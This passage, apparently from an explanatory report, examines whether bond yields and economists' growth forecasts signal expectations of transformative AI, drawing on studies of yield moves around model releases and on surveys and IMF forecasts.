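Strategists at the bank ING estimated that AI accounted for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields (Financial Express, *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*). They attributed about 70% of AI's share to hopes for faster growth and 25% to company borrowing. The National Memo puts the rise in the 10-year yield over the previous year at about one percentage point. On ING's estimates, hopes for growth would then account for about 0.14 points of it. With θ at 2, that corresponds to about 0.07 points of extra expected growth a year. Investors may well have become more optimistic about AI, but an increase this small is far from what they would expect in a takeoff.

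#### What bond yields do when new models come out

Researchers can separate AI's effect on bond yields from other causes by looking at how yields move around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies the releases of 30 major models by four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

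The fall was concentrated around releases that also moved Metaculus forecasts of general AI earlier. The researchers compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates and other events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, and checked that the pattern did not depend on any one, two or three releases. They concluded that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously.

But this is the opposite of what the theory of Chow and colleagues predicts, if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. In a simple version of the theory, the average release would mean that investors lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Both seem odd responses to an impressive new model.

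Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI news might shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving buyers of safe bonds with worse prospects even as the economy improves. Wealthy people might save more of their gains and buy more bonds, or investors might expect the government's finances to improve. The data don't show which explanation is right. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a strong effect in the opposite direction. In that model, people who own more wealth when transformative AI arrives get a larger share of the AI workforce, and interest rates rise well before the technology exists.

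The type of model may matter too. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. Because these effects partly cancel out, yields could show little overall change even while investors were learning a good deal about AI.

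Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". The theory assumes that money is worth much less to people once they are rich. If AI mainly creates new goods that people are eager to buy, as in Trammell's models, money may keep more of its value and interest rates may rise less.

Interest rates could therefore give planners the earliest warning, but they are the hardest signal to interpret. Rates might rise because of government debt, and AI progress might even lower them. They also give warning only if investors notice the danger. People who expect extinction can't collect on a bet that it will happen, so they can gain only by borrowing and spending now, which limits how far they can move the market.

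### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

The IMF's central forecasts for 2026 and 2027 contain no takeoff, and it calls the medium-term outlook "lackluster". However, in a 2026 study cited by Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter argue that the boom in technology companies' capital spending, together with industry forecasts, implies that the companies expect high GDP growth, although with great uncertainty. The companies could be wrong, and their spending reflects hopes for their own profits as much as for the world economy.

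Academic economists have been more cautious than AI researchers. In a 2023 survey of European economists that Chow and colleagues describe, 64% said AI would raise world growth to between 4% and 6% over the next decade, though many of them added that the increase would probably be smaller. The other 36% expected no change. Even at 6% growth, output would take about 12 years to double, three times as long as the four-year criterion. The survey is three years old, and AI revenue was then a tiny fraction of its present level.

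An ordinary growth forecast for the next year or two does not rule out a takeoff soon afterwards. If AI revenue tripled every year from its 2026 level, AI would add only about 0.2 points to world growth in 2027, less than the IMF later revises its growth figure for a typical year. The first annual growth figure above 5% would come out in January 2031, and the first one-year doubling of world output would begin less than two years later.
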